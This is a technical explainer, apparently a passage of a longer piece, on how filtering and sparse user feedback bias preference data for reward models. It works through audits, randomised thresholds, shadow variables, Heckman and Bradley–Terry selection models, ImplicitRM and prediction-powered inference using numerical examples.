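Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up would respond, which Neusy and colleagues consider unrealistic today. If some people refuse, the usual correction gives more weight to those who answer, which again assumes that the missing answers are random. If 20 of the 60 people in the example refused and 5 of the other 40 preferred the longer answer, the overall share could be from 59% to 68%, before accounting for sampling error.

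Neusy and colleagues used simulations based on real business surveys to study how to spend a fixed follow-up budget. The best approach was roughly to choose the smallest sample that would use up the budget and keep calling each business until it responded or refused. A larger sample would have left more businesses that had done neither. A developer with money for 60 completed judgments should therefore follow up persistently on a small sample rather than send 300 requests and take the first 60 replies.

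The developer should also finish filtering before drawing the sample. In postal surveys, replies that arrive after the follow-up sample has been drawn make it hard to estimate without bias, and restoring discards to the dataset after sampling would cause the same problem.

An audit that collects new judgments on the discards can also mislead if its instructions or annotators differ from the original ones. New instructions that ask for concise answers would produce more votes for the shorter answer, whatever the original annotators thought. New annotators may also have different preferences, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can bias reward estimates and produce a model that suits the wrong population. If a developer's own staff judged the discards again, the resulting dataset would mix their preferences with those of the original annotators.

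Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that working conditions bias annotators in the same direction. If so, sixty labels from three people on one tiring afternoon would carry less information than the margin of error implies.

Unstable preferences bias an audit even if people change their minds at random. Suppose the original annotators judge the discards again and each has a 10% chance of switching. About 3 of the 30 who preferred the longer answer switch away from it, and 24 of the 240 others switch to it. An audit of all 270 would find 51 votes for the longer answer instead of 30, which would bring its overall share to 62.1%. The switches don't cancel out, because the filter discarded many more votes from one side than from the other. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues, so the actual rate of switching could be higher.

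A developer can detect these problems by including some retained comparisons in the audit without telling the annotators which are which. If 10% of the labels switched, the longer answer's share among the retained comparisons would fall from 78.1% to 72.5%. The developer couldn't tell from the drop whether the instructions, the annotators or unstable preferences were responsible, but could combine the new labels for the retained and discarded comparisons to estimate the longer answer's share if the auditors judged all 1,000, which is 58% here. Marlin and colleagues made a similar check on about 1,700 cases in which a user had rated the same song both in normal use and in the study, and found good agreement between the two ratings.

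### Randomised thresholds

Developers can also vary the filter. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) did something similar by randomly assigning different payments for taking part in a Norwegian survey. This created groups that were alike except in how many people took part. Without nonresponse bias, the groups' average answers should have matched, but they differed substantially.

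A developer could apply this idea to a filter by randomly assigning comparisons to a strict or a loose threshold. Suppose the strict filter retains 95% of labels that favor the longer answer and 40% of the others, while the loose one retains 97% and 70%. If 60% of labels favor the longer answer before filtering, 78.1% would favor it after the strict filter and 67.5% after the loose one. A difference too large to be due to chance shows that retention depends on the preference, provided the developer measures it among similar comparisons. Across the whole dataset, the shares could also differ because the thresholds change the mix of topics.

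Equal shares would not prove that the discards are MAR, since both filters might delete the same minority votes. A looser filter isn't necessarily less biased, either. Statistics Norway linked the survey to administrative records, so Dutz and colleagues knew the employment and earnings of non-participants. Higher payments raised participation but increased the bias, and adjusting for observed characteristics did little to reduce it. They found signs that people who declined and people who never saw the invitation differed from participants in opposite directions.

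A filter with several rules could behave the same way. If the developer relaxed only the rule that had removed the 30 votes for the longer answer, retention would rise from 73% to 76%, but the longer answer's share would rise from 78.1% to 78.9%, further from the true share.

The safest design lets a random fraction of labelled comparisons bypass the filter. If 1% of a million comparisons bypassed it, the 10,000 labels would give the overall share to within about 1 percentage point. They would also come from the original annotators under the original instructions, which avoids the problems with asking people again. This doesn't work for users who never click, because no filter removed their preferences.

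### Shadow variables

When nobody can recover the missing preferences, a shadow variable $Z$ may help. This is a measurement, recorded for every comparison, that is related to the preference $Y$ but independent of retention $R$ given $Y$ and the observed features $X$.

*Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) gives an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers did not return their assessments, possibly because of what they would have reported. Every child also had a parent's assessment. The parent's view probably resembled the teacher's, but was unlikely to affect whether a teacher with a given opinion replied.

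A second person's vote could play the parent's role for preference data. Suppose a second person judges all 1,000 comparisons and the filter ignores these votes. Among the retained comparisons, the second person picks the longer answer 80% of the time when the first person did, and 30% of the time when the first person did not. If the second vote has no other connection with retention, the same rates apply to the discards. Suppose 96 of the 270 discards have a second vote for the longer answer. If $n$ is the number of missing first votes for the longer answer, then

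$$0.8\,n + 0.3\,(270 - n) = 96,$$

which gives $n = 30$. If the filter had ignored the label, there would have been about 186 such second votes instead of 96.

Miao and colleagues show that a two-valued shadow variable is enough to recover a two-valued outcome. It isn't generally enough for a three-valued outcome, so a developer who counts ties would need a second vote that also allows ties, or an extra assumption.

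The method is less precise than an audit. In this example, its 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points even with 1,000 second votes, compared with 2 points for the audit of 60 discards. It also becomes useless if the second vote is only weakly related to the first. If the rates were 52% and 48% instead of 80% and 30%, one extra second vote among the discards would change the estimate of $n$ by 25.

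The condition on retention is harder to satisfy, and the retained data can't confirm it. It fails if the developer drops comparisons on which the two people disagree, or if an unrecorded flaw in an answer both makes the second person dislike it and triggers the filter.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows that the shadow-variable approach fails almost by design when a predictive score determines which data are kept. Bücker studied a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applications, using a score based on 13 characteristics. Only accepted applicants have a repayment record. An earlier analysis he co-wrote used time at the current address as a shadow variable because it hardly affected acceptance, but it hardly predicted repayment either. Four of the 13 characteristics showed no clear sign of affecting acceptance directly, and all four were weak predictors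 of repayment.

Bücker proves that this follows from how people are accepted. When a score built to predict an outcome decides who is accepted, any characteristic the score uses also affects acceptance directly, so that characteristic can't be a shadow variable. In his simulations, a characteristic that the score used only in part was no better as a shadow variable than one it used in full.

A judge model trained to predict human preferences has much the same structure. If length or formatting affects its score, that feature also affects which labels the filter deletes, even among people with the same preference. A shadow variable for such a filter must contain information about the preference that the judge model couldn't use.

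People's later behaviour might provide a shadow variable. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao use a patient's later clinical measurements as a shadow variable for a missing health outcome. In a chat application, the equivalent might be whether the user soon asks the same question again. But a user in a hurry may neither click nor return, whatever they thought of the answer, which would violate the condition on retention.

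Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong suggest having a language model assess each conversation. They did this with customer-service chats, some of which the customers had not rated. Given the customer's actual rating, the assessments did little or nothing to help predict whether the customer would leave one. The assessments don't have to be accurate, but if they are only weakly informative, they give a range for the average rating instead of a single value. In experiments with real dialogues and partly simulated data, the ranges were about 89% narrower than without the assessments.

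This is more promising for silent users than for filtered labels. Users don't see the language model's assessment before deciding whether to click, so it can't directly influence their decision. If the same model had filtered the labels, its assessment would have affected which ones were deleted.

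## How do selection models estimate preferences that were never observed?

A selection model describes both what people prefer and how likely each comparison is to stay in the data given that preference. Fitting the two parts together can yield an estimate of the missing preferences, but the estimate relies on an untestable assumption that differs from model to model.

### Heckman's two equations

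The best-known selection model comes from a 1979 paper by the economist James Heckman. Economists use it when, for example, they observe wages only for people who have jobs, and people who would earn little are less likely to take a job.

The original model needs a numerical outcome, such as a score for how strongly someone prefers the longer of two answers. The first equation describes this score, and the second describes whether the comparison stays in the data:

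$$Y^* = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad R = 1 \text{ if } w^\top\gamma + u > 0.$$

Here $x$ contains the features that affect the preference, $w$ contains the features that affect retention, and the errors $\varepsilon$ and $u$ stand for everything the analyst hasn't measured. Heckman assumed that the errors are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ is $\sigma$, and that of $u$ is set to 1.

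If $\rho = 0$, retention depends only on recorded features and the discards are MAR. If $\rho$ is positive, people who like the longer answer more than their recorded features would predict are also more likely to have their scores kept. The average score among the retained comparisons is then too high:

$$E[Y^* \mid x, w, R=1] = x^\top\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(w^\top\gamma), \qquad \lambda(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)},$$

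where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The last term is Heckman's correction. It is small when nearly everything stays and large when little does. If $\rho = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 2$, the average is too high by 0.11 points at a retention rate of 95%, by 0.45 points at 73% and by 1.16 points at 30%.

Heckman estimated the model in two steps. The analyst first predicts retention from $w$, using both the retained and the discarded comparisons, and calculates $\lambda$ for each retained one. The analyst then fits a linear regression of the retained scores on $x$ and $\lambda$. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\sigma$, and the other coefficients no longer include the effect of the filter. The first step needs the features of the discarded comparisons but not their labels, so if a developer deletes whole rows, no one who later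 uses the data can perform that step.

### The version for a binary preference

Most preference datasets record only which answer won, so the outcome equation becomes $Y = 1$ if $x^\top\beta + \varepsilon > 0$, with $\sigma$ set to 1. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) explains that a comparison model with normal errors is Thurstone's 1927 model, and that replacing them with logistic errors gives the Bradley–Terry model.

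Adding $\lambda$ to a logistic regression would not remove the bias exactly, because the correction above holds for averages of a linear outcome. The analyst instead maximises the joint likelihood of three possible records:

$$\begin{aligned} P(Y=1, R=1) &= \Phi_2(x^\top\beta,\; w^\top\gamma;\; \rho),\\ P(Y=0, R=1) &= \Phi_2(-x^\top\beta,\; w^\top\gamma;\; -\rho),\\ P(R=0) &= 1 - \Phi(w^\top\gamma), \end{aligned}$$

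where $\Phi_2$ is the cumulative probability of two normal variables with the given correlation.

In the 1,000-comparison example, the counts of 570, 160 and 270 provide two independent proportions, but the model has three unknowns: the preference, the retention rate and the correlation $\rho$. Every value of $\rho$ therefore fits the counts perfectly if the estimated preference is adjusted to match. The estimated share of people who prefer the longer answer is 83% if $\rho$ is −0.5, 78% if it is 0, 69% if it is 0.5, and the true 60% if it is 0.86.

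### A variable that changes retention but not preference

The usual remedy is to include a variable in $w$ that affects whether a comparison stays in the dataset but not which answer people prefer. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction. A shadow variable must meet roughly the reverse condition.

Suppose the developer sends another 1,000 randomly assigned comparisons through a looser version of the filter, which keeps 598 labels for the longer answer and 302 for the shorter. For each batch, the table gives the implied share of people who prefer the longer answer under different correlations.

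| Assumed correlation | Strict batch | Loose batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% |
| 0.86 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 57% | 60% |

Random assignment gives the two batches the same underlying share, apart from sampling error. The columns agree only at a correlation of 0.86, which gives the correct share of 60%. The loose batch narrows the estimate most because it lacks only a tenth of its labels, so the share it implies stays between 60% and 66% for any correlation from 0 to 1.

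Threshold changes between batches are a good candidate for such a variable if the developer makes them at random, but a poor one if the developer tightened the threshold because a new batch had harder prompts, since the prompts also affect preferences. Reviewer strictness could work too. If comparisons are assigned to reviewers at random and some reviewers reject twice as many as others, a comparison's chance of exclusion depends partly on which reviewer gets it. Sending medical questions to the strictest reviewer would make the assignment non-random. A new version of a judge model is riskier than a new threshold, because it may change which answers the filter tends to keep as well as how many labels it deletes.

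Without such a variable, an analyst who has many kinds of comparison can still get an estimate, but it depends entirely on the assumed error distribution. If $w$ contains the same features as $x$, the correction term is a slightly curved function of variables already in the regression. Between retention rates of 16% and 84%, a straight line accounts for about 99% of the variation in $\lambda$. The effect of the filter is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the features, so standard errors grow and small changes to the model can change the estimates a lot. In the binary version, the estimated correlation may reach 1 or −1.

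A selection model with a valid exclusion variable still needs the normal distribution. In the earlier example of random thresholds, the looser filter kept 97% of the labels for the longer answer and 70% of the others. A correlation of about 0.70 describes that filter, compared with 0.86 for the strict one. A model that assumed one correlation for both would put the share at 58% instead of 60%. The error is small, but the analyst would have no warning of it because the model would fit all the retained counts perfectly.

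The correlation $\rho$ has a direction, so the analyst must code $Y$ to match whatever the filter favours. If $Y$ records whether the left-hand answer won and the order is random, a filter that favours longer answers produces a positive correlation in half of the comparisons and a negative one in the other half. A model with a single $\rho$ would estimate it at about zero, which would look like no selection.

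The model also assumes that the chance of retention rises or falls steadily as the unmeasured part of the preference gets stronger. No value of $\rho$ describes feedback that is kept at both ends of the range and lost in the middle, as happens when a rule drops ties or when users of a chat application click only if an answer delights or annoys them.

### A Bradley–Terry model with gaps

Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012) applied the same idea to comparisons in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*. They joined a Bradley–Terry model of people's choices to a second model of which choices were missing. They considered MCAR and MNAR the most likely mechanisms for comparisons and built a variant for each.

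Hatzinger and Dittrich (2011), in *prefmod*, a talk about their software of that name, give the formulas. Let $y_{jk}$ be 1 if someone prefers item $j$ to item $k$, and −1 if they prefer $k$. The chance that the comparison is missing is

$$\text{MCAR: } \sigma(\alpha_{jk}), \qquad \text{MNAR: } \sigma(\alpha_{jk} + \beta_{jk}\,y_{jk}).$$

The parameter $\beta_{jk}$ measures how much the preference itself affects whether it is missing. In the 1,000-comparison example, with the longer answer as item $j$, the discard rates of 5% and 60% correspond to $\alpha = -1.27$ and $\beta = -1.68$. The first variant counts as MCAR in their terminology even if $\alpha$ differs between pairs. If it does differ, the variant is MAR under the definitions used so far, because the pair is part of $X$.

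A selection model accounts for a missing answer by summing the likelihood over the answer's possible values. Suppose someone prefers A to B and A to C but skips the comparison of B with C. The probability of this record is the sum of two terms. The first is the probability of the two observed choices together with a preference for B over C, multiplied by the probability of a skip given those three preferences. The second is the same product with C preferred to B.

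The data still can't support a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every pair. Five items make ten pairs, and each pair provides two independent proportions, for a total of 20. If choices are independent, the model would have 24 unknowns: four gaps between the items, ten values of $\alpha$ and ten of $\beta$. Hatzinger and Dittrich therefore offer simpler versions in which all pairs share one $\beta$, or each pair's $\beta$ is the sum of one number for each item. Sharing parameters makes estimation possible but assumes that the same mechanism operates across pairs.

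Dittrich and colleagues tested the approach on a survey about five qualities of a good teacher and found little evidence that the missing comparisons were MNAR. Course slides by Dittrich and Hatzinger (2011), *Paired Comparison Preference Models*, probably describe the same survey. In 2006, 239 education students in Vienna compared qualities such as well-structured lessons and support for every pupil, and left some comparisons blank.

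With a sample of that size, the result is weak evidence that the gaps were harmless. Cattelan warns that the mechanisms are hard to tell apart and that distinguishing MCAR from MNAR may take a very large number of observations. Sometimes the circumstances are more informative than a test. In another Viennese survey she analyses, 303 students compared six universities, and 91 of them overlooked the comparison of Paris with Milan by accident. An oversight is unlikely to depend on which city a student would have chosen. Skipping is harder to dismiss in Hatzinger and Dittrich's example survey, in which 98 students compared hostile statements about immigrants.

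The software can't handle a language model's training data because it considers every possible pattern of answers. Cattelan gives its limit as six items, which already produce 32,768 patterns, and a seventh would raise the number to about 2 million. The August 2025 version of *prefmod* (Hatzinger and Maier, 2025) still offers some treatment of MCAR and MNAR gaps. A developer could replace the item scores with a reward model and train it on the same likelihood, but a more flexible reward model would make it harder to tell preferences from the effects of the filter.

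### Thumbs up, thumbs down and silence

Feedback buttons in chat applications leave far larger gaps in the data. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to estimate what share of all answers satisfied users when only a small, unrepresentative fraction had clicked. This share measures average satisfaction with single answers, not preference between two.

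The researchers simulated the clicks, so they knew the true share of satisfactory answers. They drew 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several models between 1 and 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory and grouped the prompts by topic. They dropped almost half of the answers because their clustering method could not place them, which left 10,232 answers in 18 topics. In each topic, satisfied users clicked at a rate between 2% and 12%, and dissatisfied users clicked up to ten times as often. The true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%.

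| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 26.2% | Not given |
| Ratings reweighted by topic | 37.9% | Not given |
| One click rate per topic, whatever the user thought | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Two click rates, the same for every topic | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
| Two click rates per topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| Two click rates per topic, informative priors | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |
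| One satisfaction rate and two click rates overall | 37.1% | 18.7–58.6% |

A prior is what a Bayesian analyst assumes about an unknown before seeing the data. The four models with weak priors missed by 22 to 33 points, and only the model with informative priors had an interval that contained the truth. When the researchers varied the maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied clicks from 1:1 to 30:1, that model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points. The plain average's error rose from 2.5 points with no such bias to 18, 36 and finally 43 points. With no bias to correct, the informative priors made the estimate worse than the plain average, with an error of 12.5 points. The abstract obscures this result by giving the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

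The priors are necessary because each topic has three unknowns and only two observed rates. Let $q$ be the share of satisfied users, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The observed rates are the products $q\,r_+$ (thumbs up) and $(1-q)\,r_-$ (thumbs down).

Suppose 1,000 answers receive 50 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. If everyone clicks 15% of the time, a third of users are satisfied. If satisfied users click 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%, half are. If the rates are 6.25% and 50%, the share is 80%. Dividing one product by the other gives

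$$\text{log-odds}(q) = \log\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}} + \log\frac{r_-}{r_+}.$$

The last term is the same ratio of retention rates that biases a reward model trained on filtered labels, and the analyst must supply it. The informative priors centre $r_+$ on 7% and the ratio $r_-/r_+$ on 2.5. In this example, 71% of users would be satisfied if $r_+$ were exactly 7%, and 56% if the ratio were exactly 2.5. Ratios between about 1.4 and 4.6 are also quite plausible under the prior, and that range alone allows the share of satisfied users to be anywhere from 41% to 70%.

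This explains why the intervals are so wide. In 50 simulations, every interval contained the true value, but the median width was 40 points. The model with one click rate per topic had intervals about 6 points wide, and none contained the true value. Predictive tests barely distinguished the two models because both fit the observed clicks well.

The simulation shows what happens when the prior is roughly right, because the assumed 7% is the exact midpoint of the range from which the researchers drew the click rates. The researchers tell operators who don't know the rates to derive them from a dashboard by assuming that half of users are satisfied. With 5% thumbs up and 10% thumbs down, this gives a click rate of 10% and a ratio of 2.

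Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this isn't circular, because the priors are wide enough to allow other satisfaction rates. But those two values imply a satisfaction rate of exactly 50%, and so would the values derived from any other dashboard. The priors would pull the overall estimate towards the operator's initial guess. Independently measuring how often satisfied and dissatisfied people click, for example by asking a random sample of users, would avoid this.

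### Copies and clicks without a negative signal

Some feedback can only be positive. A user may copy or share an answer, but no action records a choice not to. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model on such signals. ImplicitRM scores single answers and does not use comparisons.

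The method divides users into four groups by whether they like the answer and whether they are "active", meaning inclined to copy answers they like.

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| Dislikes the answer | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

A copied answer belongs to the first group, but an uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three. ImplicitRM trains one network to predict whether users like an answer and another to predict whether they are active. It uses both predictions to estimate the probability that an uncopied answer belongs to each of those three groups, then retrains the networks on these estimates and repeats the process.

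Two assumptions make it possible to estimate unobserved preferences from copying. The first is that users copy an answer only if they like it, which excludes misclicks and people who copy an answer to complain about it. The second is that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user is active is independent of whether they like the answer. The probability of a copy is then the probability that the user is active times the probability that they like the answer.

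The share of people who copy an answer is the product of the share who like it and the share of those who then copy it, so the copy rate alone can't determine either factor. If 20% of people copy an answer, 40% could like it and half of those copy it, or 80% could like it and a quarter of those copy it. The two networks also play interchangeable roles in the likelihood, so swapping their predictions would fit the data equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but this assumes the split that the method is supposed to find. Something else has to make the right split more likely. In the main experiments, it may be the starting model, which had already been trained as a reward model.

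The researchers tested the method by hiding labels in three public datasets. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. The "best alternative" is whichever other method did best on each dataset.

| Dataset | Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
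| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, which several older methods also avoid. The advantage over the simplest approach was largest when few satisfied users copied. On UltraFeedback, it shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of satisfied users who copied rose from 10% to 90%.

The researchers also used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models to refuse harmful requests. On the HarmBench test, where a language model judged the answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 for safety with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best alternative and 0.84 with the simplest approach.

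Wang and colleagues motivate the method by observing that people copy factual answers more readily than casual conversation. Their simulation was easier than real use in an important way, because activity depended on whether the user liked the answer and not on the type of prompt. This dependence on liking contradicts the second assumption, but it matters little here because people who dislike an answer never copy it. The harder case, in which the reward model might learn which kinds of answers people copy rather than which they like, remains largely untested.

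### Evaluating a new policy from incomplete records

Wei and colleagues deal with a related problem. A hospital or company wants to use records of decisions made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would have done, but the outcomes are MNAR. The new policy may also respond to missing data. For example, a chatbot could ask a follow-up question whenever the user left no rating.

Their method doesn't model the filter. Instead, it converts the shadow variable, a later measurement, into a substitute for the missing outcome with what statisticians call a bridge function. In the earlier example of a second vote, 80% of second votes were for the longer answer when the first vote was, and 30% when it was not. Counting each second vote for the longer answer as 1.4 and each of the others as −0.6 gives the right average in both groups:

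$$0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1, \qquad 0.3 \times 1.4 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.$$

Of the 270 discards, 96 had a second vote for the longer answer and 174 did not. The bridge assigns 1.4 to each of the 96 and $-0.6$ to each of the 174, which gives $96 \times 1.4 - 174 \times 0.6 = 30$, the true number of missing first votes for the longer answer. Neither 1.4 nor $-0.6$ makes sense as a vote, but the average over the discards is correct.

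Wei and colleagues learn such a function from the records with known outcomes and use it to fill in the missing outcomes. They then calculate the new policy's total value by working backwards from the last decision to the first, so an error at one stage carries over into all the earlier ones.

The researchers tested the method on 13,943 intensive care stays by patients with sepsis. Each record covered ten four-hour periods, and the outcome was improvement in an organ failure score. All the outcomes were known, so the researchers could delete some and compare the results with those from the complete data.

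| Outcomes deleted | Error of bridge method | Error when ignoring the gaps | Error of ordinary imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 1.59 | 3.27 |
| 80% | 2.66 | 9.44 | 17.70 |

Ordinary imputation did worse than ignoring the missing values, which can also happen when a model replaces discarded labels. In separate simulations, the bridge method's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the other methods' errors often levelled off.

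These results are strong, but they come from a case in which the researchers controlled the deletions. With real gaps, recording an outcome may affect what happens next. A nurse who records a bad score may also change the treatment, and clicking thumbs down in a chat application may open a form that changes what the user writes next.

### The price of an estimate

| Model | What it assumes | How a developer could support the assumption |
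|---|---|---|
| Heckman, binary version | Something changes retention but not preference, and the errors are jointly normal | Randomise thresholds or reviewers; the error distribution remains an assumption |
| Dittrich and colleagues | Bradley–Terry holds, and different pairs share the same causes of missing answers | Collect many more comparisons per pair |
| Morandi and Viswanathan | The analyst roughly knows how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click | Ask a random sample of users |
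| ImplicitRM | A copy means approval, and activity is unrelated to approval given the text | Ask some users why they did or didn't copy |
| Wei and colleagues | What happens next depends on the outcome but not on whether it was recorded | Keep the interface the same after a click as after silence |

Randomised thresholds are the easiest of these to arrange for filtered labels, since the developer already controls the filter. Silent users are harder to handle because no one controls their reasons for not clicking. The most useful step is often to ask a few of them directly and use their answers to correct the model's estimates for everyone else.

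## Can a small human sample correct model-written labels?

A few hundred human labels can correct the average error in many thousands of model-written ones if the developer chose the human-labelled comparisons at random, or with known probabilities. Human labels left after filtering don't meet this condition, so using them to correct a judge model can replace the judge's bias with the filter's.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

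The simplest correction, inverse probability weighting, needs no judge model. Each label is weighted by one divided by its probability of being in the data, so in the audit of 60 out of 270 discards, each audited label counted as 4.5 discards. If the developer in the 1,000-comparison example published the filter's retention rates of 95% and 40%, anyone could use these weights to recover the original counts of 600 and 400 labels.

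Usually the analyst has to estimate each comparison's chance of being kept from recorded features. In the earlier example, the filter kept 420 of 500 programming comparisons and 310 of 500 cooking ones, so each programming label counts as 1/0.84 and each cooking label as 1/0.62. This gives the same 75.9% as weighting the topics equally. To estimate the share among the discards alone, *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) would weight each retained label by the odds that a comparison of its type is discarded. Those odds are 80 to 420 for programming and 190 to 310 for cooking, which gives 69.9%.

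As *Semi-supervised inference using unlabeled summary statistics* (2024) explains, such weights work only if the analyst has measured everything that affects both the preference and the chance that a comparison is labeled. Every type of comparison must also have some chance of being labeled.

Doubly robust estimation adds a model of the preferences. Let $m(X)$ be the predicted probability that the longer answer wins and $\pi(X)$ the estimated chance that a comparison has a human label. With $N$ comparisons in total, the estimate is

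$$\hat\theta_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(X_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i}{\pi(X_i)}\big(Y_i - m(X_i)\big).$$

The first term uses predictions for every comparison, and the second corrects them using the weighted prediction errors on the labelled comparisons. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that under MAR the estimate is right in large samples if either $m$ or $\pi$ is correct.

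In the example, suppose the model wrongly predicts 70% for both topics. With the correct retention rates of 84% and 62%, the formula still gives 75.9%. It gives the same answer if the model is right about both topics but the analyst wrongly uses a retention rate of 73% for each. If the model and the retention rates are both wrong in these ways, the result is 78.1%, the same as with no correction. If the filter's decisions depended on the labels themselves, 75.9% is also wrong, because the retained labels are not enough to estimate $m$ or $\pi$ correctly.

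### Measuring the judge's error

Prediction-powered inference is the simplest version of this idea. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply a model to every case, measure its average error on a small labelled sample and subtract that error. If $\tilde Y$ is the judge's label and $S$ is a random sample of $n$ comparisons with human labels, the estimated share is

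$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\big(Y_i - \tilde Y_i\big).$$

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same formula as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976. It is also the doubly robust formula with the same probability $\pi$ of a human label for every comparison. PPI therefore requires human labels to be missing completely at random (MCAR), unless the analyst adds weights, but it requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy.

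Suppose a judge model picks the longer answer in 90% of 1,000 comparisons. The developer has people label 200 of them, chosen at random. In this sample, people prefer the longer answer in 120 comparisons (60%), and the judge picks it in 180 (90%). The judge's average error in the sample is therefore 30 points. Subtracting that from the judge's 90% rate over all 1,000 comparisons gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

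However, the 200 human labels give 60% on their own. The judge can help only by making this estimate more precise, and this judge helps little. The standard error is about 3.1 points with the human labels alone. If the judge's picks are unrelated to individual people's votes, the correction raises the standard error to 3.6 points, because it adds the judge's random variation to the people's.

An extension called PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

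$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_S + \lambda\,\big(\bar{\tilde Y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\tilde Y}_S\big).$$

Here $\bar Y_S$ is the human share in the sample, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's shares in the whole dataset and in the sample. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, so $\lambda$ is near 0 when the judge's choices are nearly uncorrelated with people's. Even if our judge picked the longer answer for all 600 people who prefer it, and for 300 of the other 400, the best $\lambda$ would reduce the standard error only to 2.8 points.

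Better judges help more, but most of the human labels are still needed. Norman and colleagues found no judge model with a kappa above 0.51 on MT-Bench. If the judge chooses each of the two outcomes as often as people do, kappa equals the correlation between their labels. With a large pool of judge-labelled comparisons, a correlation of 0.51 cuts the variance by 26%, so 740 human labels plus the judge are about as informative as 1,000 human labels alone.

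### Correcting with filtered labels

Suppose the developer corrects the same judge with the 730 retained labels instead of a random sample. People preferred the longer answer in 78.1% of these. If the judge picks the longer answer in 90% of them, as it does overall, its measured error is 11.9 points. Subtracting this error from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 78.1%, the same share as in the filtered data.

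The table compares this with other cases. The "partly accurate" judge picks the longer answer for everyone who prefers it and for three quarters of the rest.

| Human labels used for the correction | Human share | Judge's share in the same comparisons | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 60.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Retained labels, judge unrelated to individual votes | 78.1% | 90.0% | 78.1% |
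| Retained labels, partly accurate judge | 78.1% | 94.5% | 73.6% |
| Labels left after the same judge deleted every disagreement | 93.1% | 93.1% | 90.0% |

A partly accurate judge removes some of the filter's bias, because its verdicts on the discards reflect some of the missing preferences. The last row shows the most worrying case. If a developer deletes every label that contradicts a judge and then measures the judge's error on the rest, the measured error is zero, so the corrected estimate is the judge's own 90%, however many labels remain.

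Song and colleagues tested this kind of failure with data on house prices at 46,418 locations. They made expensive locations 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a recorded price, then estimated how prices relate to income, night-time lighting and road length. Five prediction-based methods and an analysis of the recorded prices alone all gave biased results. The bias generally grew as the recorded prices were more strongly skewed towards expensive locations.

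A correction can also fail if the judge was trained on the same labels used to correct it. In another test, Song and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 prices and used 1,000 of the same prices to correct it. For three of the four coefficients, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time. When they trained the model only on the other 1,000 prices, the figure was 88% or more for every coefficient. A developer who fine-tunes a judge on human labels therefore needs to either set aside different labels for the correction or split the labels into parts and use each part to correct a judge trained on the others.

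The filtered labels are still useful alongside an audit sample. The developer can keep all 730, use the judge only for the 270 discards, and measure the judge's error on the audited discards.

### Debiased DPO

Training a reward model requires the right preference for each type of comparison, not just a correct overall share. Suppose 80% of people prefer the longer answer on programming and 40% on cooking, while the judge picks it 90% of the time on both. Subtracting the average error of 30 points gives 60% for each topic, which hides a real difference of 40 points. Mozer describes the same problem in experiments with model-scored essays, where the judge's error differs between the treated and untreated groups. Collecting more human labels doesn't reduce this bias, but a separate correction for each group removes it.

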